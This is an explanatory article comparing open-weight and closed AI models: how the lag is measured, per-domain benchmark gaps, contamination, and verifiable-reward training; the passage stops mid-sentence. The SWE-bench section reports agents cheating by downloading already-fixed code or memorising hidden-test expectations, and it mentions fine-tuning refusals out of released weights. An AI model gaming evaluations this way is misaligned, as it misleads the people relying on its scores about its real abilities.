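# Why open-weight AI models catch up faster in some domains than in others

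## Open-weight models and how their lag is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chat website or a paid programming interface (API). For most of the past four years, the best closed models have outperformed the best open-weight ones, and open-weight models have reached the same level some months later. The length of this delay, called the lag, varies with the kind of task and varies a good deal with the method of measurement.

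In late 2026 the leading closed models come from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while most of the leading open-weight models come from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, highest among open-weight models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo highest among the American ones. Other strong open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A company can release both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI published the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025 but kept its best models closed. A model can also change category. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November, so K3.1 Pro was a closed model for twelve days.

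A developer cannot take back a model's weights once other people have copies. Anyone with a copy can train the model further, even to strip out its refusals to help with harmful requests, and a safer later version does not replace the copies already in circulation. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can alter it, refuse certain requests, block an account or withdraw the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, that the growing cyber abilities of open-weight models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This permanence also helps researchers and companies, who can keep one fixed version on their own machines for as long as they like.

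### How developers train a model

Training starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next fragment. The model gains most of its general knowledge at this stage. After pretraining, it can continue a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant, or into an agent that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks. Developers train the model on worked examples, judgements about which of two answers is better, and practice tasks. They can post-train a model again without repeating pretraining. For example, K3.1 Pro is, according to Franzen, a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July.

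Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training. The model attempts a task many times, and a person, another model or a simple program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes the steps that led to high rewards more likely. Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, developers have used this method to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

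### Fitting one ability score

Researchers measure the lag using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The frontier is the best score that any publicly known model has reached by a given date, and it rises over time. The gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same date. The lag is the number of months between the first closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it.

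A chart like this needs a single score for each model, and models differ in which benchmarks they have taken. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, supplies such a score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, uses the simplest version. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

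p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The fitting procedure takes a table of which models solved which tasks and looks for the abilities and difficulties that make that table most probable.

The formula is easier to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ), so the difficulty cancels in the ratio of two models' odds on the same task, and the ratio depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale similar to chess ratings. On this scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

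CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). Each score has an uncertainty of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the true ratio is between about 11 and 18.

The same ratio of 14 produces different gaps in success rate depending on the task. Where V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, the formula predicts about 61% for GPT-5.5, a gap of 51 percentage points. Where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, it predicts about 93%, a gap of 43 points, and where V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, it predicts about 99%, a gap of 9 points. A large difference in ability therefore almost disappears on a benchmark near saturation, where the leading models all score close to the maximum.

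To produce a single number, the method makes the strong assumption that one ability governs success on every task. A model that is excellent at mathematics and weak at computer security receives a blend of the two that depends on the weights. CAISI weights five domains equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. It also holds token budgets (the amount of text a model may process on a task) and the surrounding software constant, because these affect how much of its ability a model shows on a test. To estimate the lag, CAISI fits trend lines to the scores of the best American and the best Chinese models over time. The American line runs about 8 months ahead. V4 Pro scored about as high as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier. This is a comparison of two countries, but it also serves as a comparison of closed and open-weight models because the leading Chinese model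 in the evaluation happened to be open-weight.

### Timing the crossing of thresholds

Lag can also be measured without an ability score, by timing when models reach set scores on a benchmark. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the people who run the benchmark WeirdML, does this for 17 benchmarks. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model R1 crossed several of the same ones on 20 January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months at each.

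This method requires no assumption about a single underlying ability, and anyone can check a data point by looking up two dates. But few benchmarks test every model, so the first open-weight model recorded as crossing a threshold may not be the first that could have done so. The analysts dropped a threshold when they thought an untested model would have changed the answer much. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, first made these judgements and the analysts overruled some of them, so the set of about 110 data points depends partly on judgement. The first model to cross a threshold also tends to be one that had a lucky run. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early and lengthens the measured lag. With these caveats, the analysis finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones,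 whose questions are unpublished so that models are unlikely to have trained on them.

### Looking backward and looking forward

The 4.3 months between the releases of o1-preview and R1 can be the lag for either January 2025 or September 2024, depending on the measure. The backward-looking lag in January 2025 was 4.3 months because R1, the best open-weight model, had just matched a closed model of that age. The forward-looking lag in September 2024 was also 4.3 months because that is how long it took for an open-weight model to match o1-preview, then the newest closed model. In general, if an open-weight model released at time t matches a closed model released L months earlier, L is the backward-looking lag at t and the forward-looking lag at t − L.

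People worried about a new closed model's abilities need to know its forward-looking lag, which is the time until an open-weight model matches it. This can't be measured until the match happens. On 3 December 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka uses with 368 points, and the best open-weight model had 337. Averaging only the lags that have already ended makes recent lags look short, because it leaves out the closed models that have held their lead longest. The LessWrong analysts avoid this bias by assigning each lag to the open-weight model's release date, when its length is already known. This backward-looking lag equals the forward-looking one if lags are steady, but if they are growing, the newest closed models will stay ahead for longer than the backward-looking figure suggests.

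Even the backward-looking lag changes from day to day. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, the model matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had set 64 days earlier. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model out, the lag had grown to 93 days. An estimate taken at release will therefore be shorter than an average over every day of the period.

### The overall estimates

The most widely used series of lag estimates comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3 months since January 2023, rounded from 3.5, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The average gap in ECI scores was 7 points. At times there was no lag. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, for example, rated level with the best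 closed model until o1-mini came out in September 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 4 months since January and a gap of 8 points.

The 8-point gap and the 4-month lag seem inconsistent, because Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, 8 points take almost 7 months to cover. The difference comes mostly from the rule for what counts as catching up. In the May estimate, an open-weight model matches an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the statistical resamplings of the benchmark data, so it can have a lower score and still count as level if the earlier leader is not significantly better. Epoch used a similar rule in the October estimate, and counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught GPT-4 although it scored 125 against 126. When Epoch requires the open-weight model to have the higher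 score, the May lag becomes 6 months. The remaining month is within the statistical uncertainty, since the interval for the gap runs from 7 to 11 points, and 7 points correspond to 6 months.

The same rule accounts for much of the difference between Epoch's 4-month lag and CAISI's 8-month lag. In Epoch's September 2026 data, V4 Pro scores 149.2, just under GPT-5's 150. GPT-5 was therefore the first closed model to reach V4 Pro's level, eight and a half months earlier, and the two organisations agree about this model. But a rule that accepts near ties would very probably also count V4 Pro as level with GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.3 and led until Google's Gemini 3 Pro arrived in November 2025. That shortens the lag to about 5 months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.0 and was about 5 months behind even on the strict count. The two open-weight models are less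 than two index points apart, but their strict lags differ by more than three months because the closed frontier hardly moved between August and November 2025.

As of late November 2026, the latest overall estimate in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, was from May, but Epoch's published scores allow a later one. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on its release on 16 July 2026. The first closed model to score strictly higher, GPT-5.4 Pro, had come out 4.4 months earlier, on 5 March. When K3 came out, the frontier was 5.2 points above it, which at 14 points a year is also a lag of 4.4 months.

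Others have measured the lag since May. CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released about 6 months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which was released only 3.4 months earlier. Raschka's December estimate uses another Artificial Analysis index, designed to keep the same scale over time.

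| Estimate | Open-weight side | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | best model, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best model, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the strict rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months, by release dates |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months (2 when the weights came out) |

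Both figures for GLM-5.2 describe the same model in the same summer, so the spread comes from the choice of benchmarks and how each index combines them, rather than from progress over time. DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows the effect of benchmark choice more clearly. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its technical report, V4 Pro was about level with closed models only 2 months older. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before it had results and included tests that are not public, estimated a lag of 8 months.

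## The gap in each domain and the effect of the benchmarks

DeepSeek estimated V4 Pro's lag at two months, while CAISI estimated it at eight. A handful of benchmarks account for most of the difference. On most of CAISI's tests outside computer security, V4 Pro scored within about 7 points of GPT-5.5, but on two others it scored more than 30 points lower. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, has much the same pattern of scores.

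The table gives each model's score in per cent. The ARC-AGI-2 row comes from CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, published in May, and the other rows come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are closed models from Anthropic, which gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

| Benchmark | Domain | Questions | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
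|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | public | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | public | 96.4 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | public | 95.7 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | science | public | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | science | public | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
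| SWE-bench Verified | software | public | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | software | private | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract reasoning | semi-private | 46 | – | 79 | – | – |

The three mathematics benchmarks each contain 30 to 58 competition problems for strong high-school students. Every model in the table scores at least 95% on each benchmark, and the open-weight models are level with the closed ones. V4 Pro ties with GPT-5.5 on PUMaC 2024, and Mythos Preview has the lowest score on SMT 2025.

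In science the open-weight models are close behind. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by about 5 points on both GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. For FrontierScience, CAISI used the olympiad-style problems, which have short answers that another model grades.

V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on one software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and 34 points behind on the other, PortBench. SWE-bench Verified consists of 489 real problems from 12 popular open-source projects. The agent receives a project's code and a user's report of the problem, edits the code, and is scored on whether the project's tests pass. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, has the agent rewrite a command-line tool (a program operated by typing commands) in another programming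 language. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes.

ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on coloured-grid puzzles. The model sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. CAISI used the "semi-private" set, which the foundation does not publish but a few outside parties may have seen. V4 Pro scored 33 points below GPT-5.5.

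Outside cyber, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro score within about 2 points of each other on every test they share, a difference within sampling error. But CAISI placed V4 Pro about eight months behind and GLM-5.2 about six. Some of that two-month difference comes from GLM-5.2's better cyber scores. Some may come from the choice of tests, since the 15 benchmarks behind the July estimate do not include ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro had one of its worst results.

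### Gaps in odds

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing the rows, since the same difference in ability produces a smaller gap near the top of the scale. Converting the scores to odds partly corrects for this. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5's odds are 81.0/19.0, or 4.3, and V4 Pro's are 73.6/26.4, or 2.8, a ratio of about 1.5. On PortBench, the odds are 3.5 and 0.78, a ratio of 4.5. The next table gives the ratio of each closed model's odds to V4 Pro's.

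| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| FrontierScience | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| PortBench | 4.5 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 4.4 | – | – |

These ratios are only indicative, especially for PortBench, where the score is continuous. A model could reach 44% by porting 44% of the programs perfectly and failing the rest, or by porting every program badly enough to fail 56% of its tests. Its odds would be the odds of finishing a task only in the first case. The ratios are also subject to sampling error. If the two scores in each ratio move by one standard error in opposite directions, GPT-5.5's ratio ranges from 3.2 to 6.7 on PortBench and from 1.2 to 2.0 on SWE-bench Verified. These ranges do not overlap, so the contrast is unlikely to be due to chance.

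None of the ratios is close to 14, the figure that follows from CAISI's ability scores for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro, partly because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose that GPT-5.5 has exactly 14 times V4 Pro's odds on every task, and that V4 Pro solves 5% of the hard half of a benchmark and 83% of the easy half, for an average of 44%. GPT-5.5 would then solve about 42% of the hard half and 99% of the easy half, for an average of 70%. The ratio of the odds calculated from these averages is only about 3. The ratios in the table therefore understate the difference on individual tasks, especially on benchmarks where many tasks are either trivial or nearly impossible for both models.

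The mathematics scores are too close to the maximum to measure the gap precisely. On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 missed fewer than one of the 58 problems on average, and V4 Pro missed two or three. This 3-point difference gives an odds ratio of 3.4, more than twice the ratio on SWE-bench Verified, but moving each score by one standard error puts the ratio anywhere from 1.5 to almost 10. With so few errors, the gap in ability could be small or larger than the gap on PortBench. These tests show that open-weight models have caught up on high-school competition problems with short answers, but not whether they have caught up in mathematics as a whole.

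The size of the gap in software also depends on which closed model V4 Pro is compared with. Against GPT-5.5, V4 Pro looks much worse on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified. Against Opus 4.8, it looks slightly better on PortBench, with a ratio of 2.0 compared with 2.4 on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but loses to it by 17 on PortBench, so closed models differ from one another about as much as V4 Pro differs from some of them. Mythos Preview is the right model for measuring distance to the frontier because it has the top score on both tests. Against it, V4 Pro's ratio is 3.1 on SWE-bench Verified and 5.2 on PortBench. The gap is still larger on PortBench, but by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of three against GPT-5.5.

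### Why catch-up looks faster on old public benchmarks

Researchers usually publish a benchmark's questions so that others can run the test. Copies spread through code repositories, papers and forum posts, and some end up in the web text that developers gather for pretraining. A model trained on a question and its answer can reproduce the answer from memory. This contamination need not be deliberate. Developers try to filter out test questions, but a filter that looks for exact matches will miss paraphrases and translations.

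Contamination raises the scores of both closed and open-weight models, but it also shortens the measured lag, because the open-weight model in each comparison is newer. Suppose a benchmark appears in January, a closed model with training data up to February scores 70%, and an open-weight model with training data up to August matches it. The open-weight model's data include six more months of copies of the questions, so part of its score may come from memorization, and it might have needed several more months to match the closed model on fresh questions.

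Models can get the solutions to SWE-bench Verified unusually easily. The benchmark's problems come from real projects whose maintainers fixed them long ago, so newer versions of the public code contain the solutions. A model may have read the fixed code during pretraining, or it may find it during the test. CAISI gives an example of this kind of cheating from its own evaluations, when it let agents use the internet to install the software packages that a task needed. An agent could use the same connection to download the newer version of the project.

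PortBench closes off some of these routes, because CAISI has not published the tasks and scores the new program with test cases that the agent never sees. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), an academic benchmark that also has agents port whole programs, explains that agents able to read the tests can memorise what each one expects, which raises the score without showing that they understand the program. It therefore tests from outside, sending the original program and the port the same commands or web requests and checking that they behave alike.

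A developer can also raise a score without training on leaked questions. Once a benchmark becomes prominent, every developer knows the form of its tasks. Each SWE-bench Verified task, for example, consists of a project, a report of a problem and a set of tests. A developer can build thousands of practice tasks in that form and train on them. The model acquires a real skill, but it may be narrower than the score suggests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare a model trained this way to a high-school student whose teachers prepare the class for the SAT. Closed developers also train models this way. The people who run WeirdML, a private test of machine-learning coding, suspect that open-weight developers depend on it more, because the large closed developers have more varied data and more business customers who report how the models perform in real use, but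 they label this as speculation.

On a saturated benchmark, an open-weight model that reaches 96% a year after a closed one appears to have caught up completely, because the closed models' progress in the meantime barely raises their scores.

All three effects probably contribute to the results in RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026), an industry analyst firm's survey of public benchmark scores. It found that open-weight models took 18 months to match GPT-4 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 13 months on one test of short programming problems and one of competition mathematics. They matched GPT-4o on the same benchmarks within seven months. More recently, DeepSeek matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond after three months, and the Chinese developer MiniMax matched it on SWE-bench Verified after one. RedMonk concluded that the catch-up cycle seems to be speeding up.

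RedMonk listed contamination and developers' self-reported scores among its caveats. It also chose benchmarks old enough to have a history of scores, which excluded newer, harder ones and biased the trend towards faster catch-up. When GPT-4 arrived, these tests still separated strong models from weak ones, but by the time GPT-4o arrived, scores had much less room to rise. An open-weight model therefore needed only a slightly higher score to match GPT-4o than to match GPT-4, even if the real difference in ability was large.

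### Public and private benchmarks compared

If these effects matter, lags should be longer on private benchmarks than on public ones. In the WeirdML team's threshold analysis, the lag was about four months longer on the eight private benchmarks than on the nine public ones. On both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, which is the opposite of RedMonk's trend. RedMonk's shorter lags come from comparing individual pairs of models on tests where scores are near the maximum, so the WeirdML team's trend deserves more weight.

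For example, R1 matched o1-preview on several other benchmarks but not on WeirdML, which asks a model to write machine-learning code for strange data sets on which standard recipes fail and lets it revise its work over five rounds. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier post about the benchmark, reported in 2025 that open-weight models had still not matched the jump that OpenAI's o1 models brought 11 months before. By then, DeepSeek had released an improved R1, and Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had released strong models.

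Contamination and tuning may not explain the whole difference of roughly four months, because the public and private groups also differ in other ways, including the source of their scores. On four of the nine public benchmarks, including MMLU and the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, most scores come from developers or outside contributors who used varying methods. Three of the private benchmarks were each run from start to finish by a single independent organisation: WeirdML, SimpleBench (a set of trick questions) and METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI agents can complete. If developers report their best runs, public scores will be too high for both closed and open-weight models, but perhaps more so for open-weight ones.

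The two groups also differ in the kind of task. The public group consists largely of exam questions and coding exercises. The private group includes ARC-AGI-2 and its predecessor, questions about long stories, and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that accounts for two of the eight entries. Open-weight models might be worse at unfamiliar puzzles and long tasks even if the questions were public.

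The WeirdML team tried to check this by splitting the benchmarks into four categories. The reasoning category had a clearly longer lag than the others. But all three of its benchmarks are private, so the extra lag could come from the kind of reasoning they test or from nobody being able to train on their questions. The team thought privacy mattered more and said there was too little data to say much about the categories. Dividing the four categories into public and private gives eight groups with an average of only 14 crossings each, and at least one group is empty. The crossings also aren't independent, because one strong release such as R1 crosses thresholds on many benchmarks at once.

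An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving every model two sets of questions written to the same specification, one published and one kept private. Any extra lag on the private set could only come from exposure to the published questions. Among these results, CAISI's software tests come closest to this experiment, because both require working code and use programs to score it. But PortBench requires an entire program and SWE-bench Verified requires a repair, so the tests differ in task length as well as secrecy.

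### Tests on which scores rise quickly

A wide gap in scores doesn't always mean a long lag. On ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro was 33 points behind GPT-5.5, about as bad as its result on PortBench. But by the threshold method, its score of 46% matches closed models from November 2025, such as Gemini 3 Pro, which are only five months older. V4 Pro would also be the first open-weight model to cross some lower thresholds, which closed models crossed eight or nine months earlier. Closed models' scores rose so steeply over the winter that a five-month lag produced a 33-point gap.

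The same pattern appears in tests of furniture assembly, which use images. Leading models do well on text, and Epoch AI has argued that visual and spatial reasoning started from a lower level and is improving quickly. At a staff retreat, its researchers laid out the labelled pieces of an IKEA product and asked models to find the step in the instruction manual where each piece first appears. The later benchmark uses 60 photos from three furniture builds. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in 10 months and that open-weight models were about 7 months behind.

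If scores on a test rise evenly by 52 points over 10 months, a 7-month lag would correspond to a gap of about 36 points, roughly the same as on PortBench or ARC-AGI-2. On SWE-bench Verified, the same lag would produce a much smaller gap because scores there have less room to rise. Lag is therefore better than the point gap for comparing domains when there are dates to calculate it from.

The seven-month lag is longer than Epoch's overall estimate of four months and its stricter estimate of six. However, the furniture test is small. Each photo is worth 1.7 points, and all the photos come from three products, so a model that gets one product wrong could lose up to a third of the marks. The result is reasonable evidence that open-weight models lag at least as much in visual reasoning as in text, but weak evidence that they lag more.

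### What developers report about their own models

DeepSeek's technical report puts V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Z.ai places GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar amounts of text. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6, and was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified.

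The choice of benchmarks alone can produce a disagreement of this size. Outside cyber, CAISI found that V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and the three mathematics tests but lost on the other four benchmarks, by 1 point on GPQA-Diamond, 5 on SWE-bench Verified, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. An evaluator who saw these results and then picked only the four benchmarks that V4 Pro won could report that it had overtaken a leading closed model from February. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, which rules out that kind of selection, but they may still not represent what people use models for.

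At least one of DeepSeek's omissions was unavoidable, because only CAISI has the PortBench tasks. Developers' reports also naturally tend to emphasise well-known public benchmarks, which let readers compare models, but these benchmarks make models released later look better than they are.

Setup accounts for more of the disagreement. V4 Pro scores about 81% on SWE-bench Verified in figures collected by RedMonk, but 74% in CAISI's test. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, its agent software and its limit on the amount of text. If that were the whole explanation, closed models should lose about as much. RedMonk places the models released around February, including Opus, between 73% and 81%, and CAISI gave Opus 4.6 a score of 79%. Opus 4.6 therefore lost at most about 2 points in CAISI's setup, while V4 Pro lost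 about 7. V4 Pro's developer may have tuned its setup more carefully for its own model, or V4 Pro may depend more on a particular setup.

On the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a statement of confidence. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. That drop is larger than the gap between the open-weight and closed models on these tests, so an independent evaluator who skipped the prompt would have found GLM-5.2 clearly behind.

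### Objections to the private tests

Much of the case for a long lag depends on tests that outsiders cannot inspect. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that three benchmarks drive CAISI's result for V4 Pro: PortBench; a cyber benchmark on which CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and estimated its results on the rest; and ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI scores differently from the public leaderboard.

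The three benchmarks do strongly influence the result. Because CAISI weights its domains equally, they carry half of the total weight across the nine benchmarks that V4 Pro took, with a fifth each for cyber and abstract reasoning and a tenth for PortBench. Without them, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by no more than about 7 points on any benchmark. But the six remaining benchmarks are all public, and four of them are close to saturation, so dropping the three removes most of the tests that can still show a difference between the models.

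The ARC Prize Foundation scores GPT-5.5 at about 85% and Opus 4.6 at about 69% on ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI scores both about 6 points lower. If CAISI's method lowered V4 Pro's score by a similar amount, the gap between V4 Pro and these two models would hardly change.

The secrecy of PortBench is a more serious problem. Nobody outside CAISI can check whether the tasks are fair, whether a few odd programs dominate the score, or whether the hidden tests require behaviour that the instructions leave unclear. CAISI promised in May to publish a fuller description, but its July report adds little beyond a definition of the score. The open-weight models' exact scores are also quite uncertain, with standard errors of about 5 points against 2.6 for GPT-5.5, but this uncertainty is far too small to account for the 34-point gap.

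Vals AI, a company that tests models, also has a benchmark for translating programs from one language to another. Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight flagship from January 2026, scored 7.0% on it, slightly below the 7.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model that Anthropic released in October 2025. A flagship that does no better than an older, small model is probably weak at this kind of work. But both models score far below the current best, so the result only loosely supports CAISI's finding about V4 Pro.

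Brand and Lambert also argue that simple test setups underestimate what models can do. CAISI's common setup is a basic agent program, but many developers train their models to work inside fuller coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Brand and Lambert want evaluators to use each model's preferred tool. They point out that porting a program looks impossible in simple setups, yet developers have ported Bun, a widely used JavaScript toolkit, from one language to another with a million lines of changes. However, GPT-5.5 passed 78% of the tests on PortBench in a simple setup, so the setup did not make porting impossible for every model.

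Evaluators have a good reason to keep the setup constant. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which covers another coding benchmark, explains that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs all models with one plain command-line agent instead of the developers' own tools to make the comparison fair. If each model used a different tool, its score would reflect the quality of both the model and the tool. However, using one tool for all may penalise models that need a specific one. Neither approach is clearly biased towards closed models. Brand and Lambert themselves disagree about the result. Brand believes that open-weight models are close in true performance, while Lambert believes that closed models lead by more.

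They also contrast CAISI's result with Epoch's index, on which the lag has stayed between three and seven months since R1. The two results differ less when the gap is measured in ability rather than time. Epoch AI (2026) describes the average gap on its index as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is also roughly the gap CAISI found between V4 Pro and the frontier.

Hosting could also lengthen the measured lag on private tests. To keep their questions secret, the WeirdML team, METR and Epoch run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the data. A hosting company may run a model with small bugs or in a compressed form, which makes it perform slightly worse than its developer intended. This degradation is hard to detect and would affect the private benchmarks most. It cannot explain CAISI's results, because CAISI downloaded the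 weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own rented servers. CAISI also reproduced the developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond. That check would catch a badly broken installation, but it could miss a fault that appears only after hours of tool use, because GPQA-Diamond asks for single answers.

Finally, some closed developers may have seen private questions. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and anyone who tests a closed model on ARC-AGI tasks has to send them to the developer's servers. Running an open-weight model on rented hardware does not expose the tasks to its developer. Any advantage would therefore go to the closed models, which would cross thresholds too early and make the lag on private benchmarks look longer. The risk is smaller for PortBench. CAISI used the closed models through cloud services, so the programs to be ported left its own systems, but the agent never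 receives the hidden tests that decide the score.

Hosting and access to questions could plausibly account for some of the four extra months on private benchmarks, but are unlikely to account for all of them. WeirdML is private and has no known leaks to closed developers, yet open-weight models had not caught up on it after 11 months. PortBench does not have the hosting problem and shows one of the largest gaps.

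### How much unevenness is left

Public tests alone give the clearest comparison between domains, because all the models had a similar chance to train for them. V4 Pro's odds of success are lower than Mythos Preview's by a factor of 3.1 on SWE-bench Verified and by factors of 1.4 and 1.8 on the two science tests, so the gap in software is about twice as large. CAISI's ability scale allows a rough conversion into time. V4 Pro is 460 points behind GPT-5.5, which corresponds to about eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. A factor of two in the odds is 120 points, or about two months.

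The two-month figure is uncertain. Ratios calculated from averages are too small, so the difference on individual tasks may be larger. But the extra gap in software disappears if GPT-5.5 replaces Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5's ratio of 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified lies within its range on the science tests. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* gives some support for a lasting weakness in software. It reports that the gaps were largest in software engineering and cyber in CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which covered 19 benchmarks and came before PortBench appeared in CAISI's published results. For visual reasoning, the furniture test suggests between one and three extra months. The mathematics tests are too easy to provide an estimate.

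Outside cyber, the lag seems to vary by about two months between domains and by about four months between public and private benchmarks. The difference between public and private benchmarks is harder to explain. Developers can train models at scale on tasks that a program can score, yet open-weight models are furthest behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which computers can grade as easily as SWE-bench Verified.

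## Rewards that a program can check

A developer training a model on competition mathematics can write a program that compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For coding tasks, the program runs tests on the model's code. Researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward. Because a computer can repeat these checks millions of times without a person reading the model's work, many researchers expect open-weight models to catch up fastest in domains where such checks exist.

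### One training step

Many open-weight developers use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant of it. Researchers from DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning, *DeepSeekMath*. A training step goes as follows:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times. It chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the attempts differ.
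2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software compares each reward with the others in the group to obtain that attempt's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less probable.

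The advantage of attempt i, as Z.ai writes it in *GLM-5* (2026), its technical report on the model of that name, is
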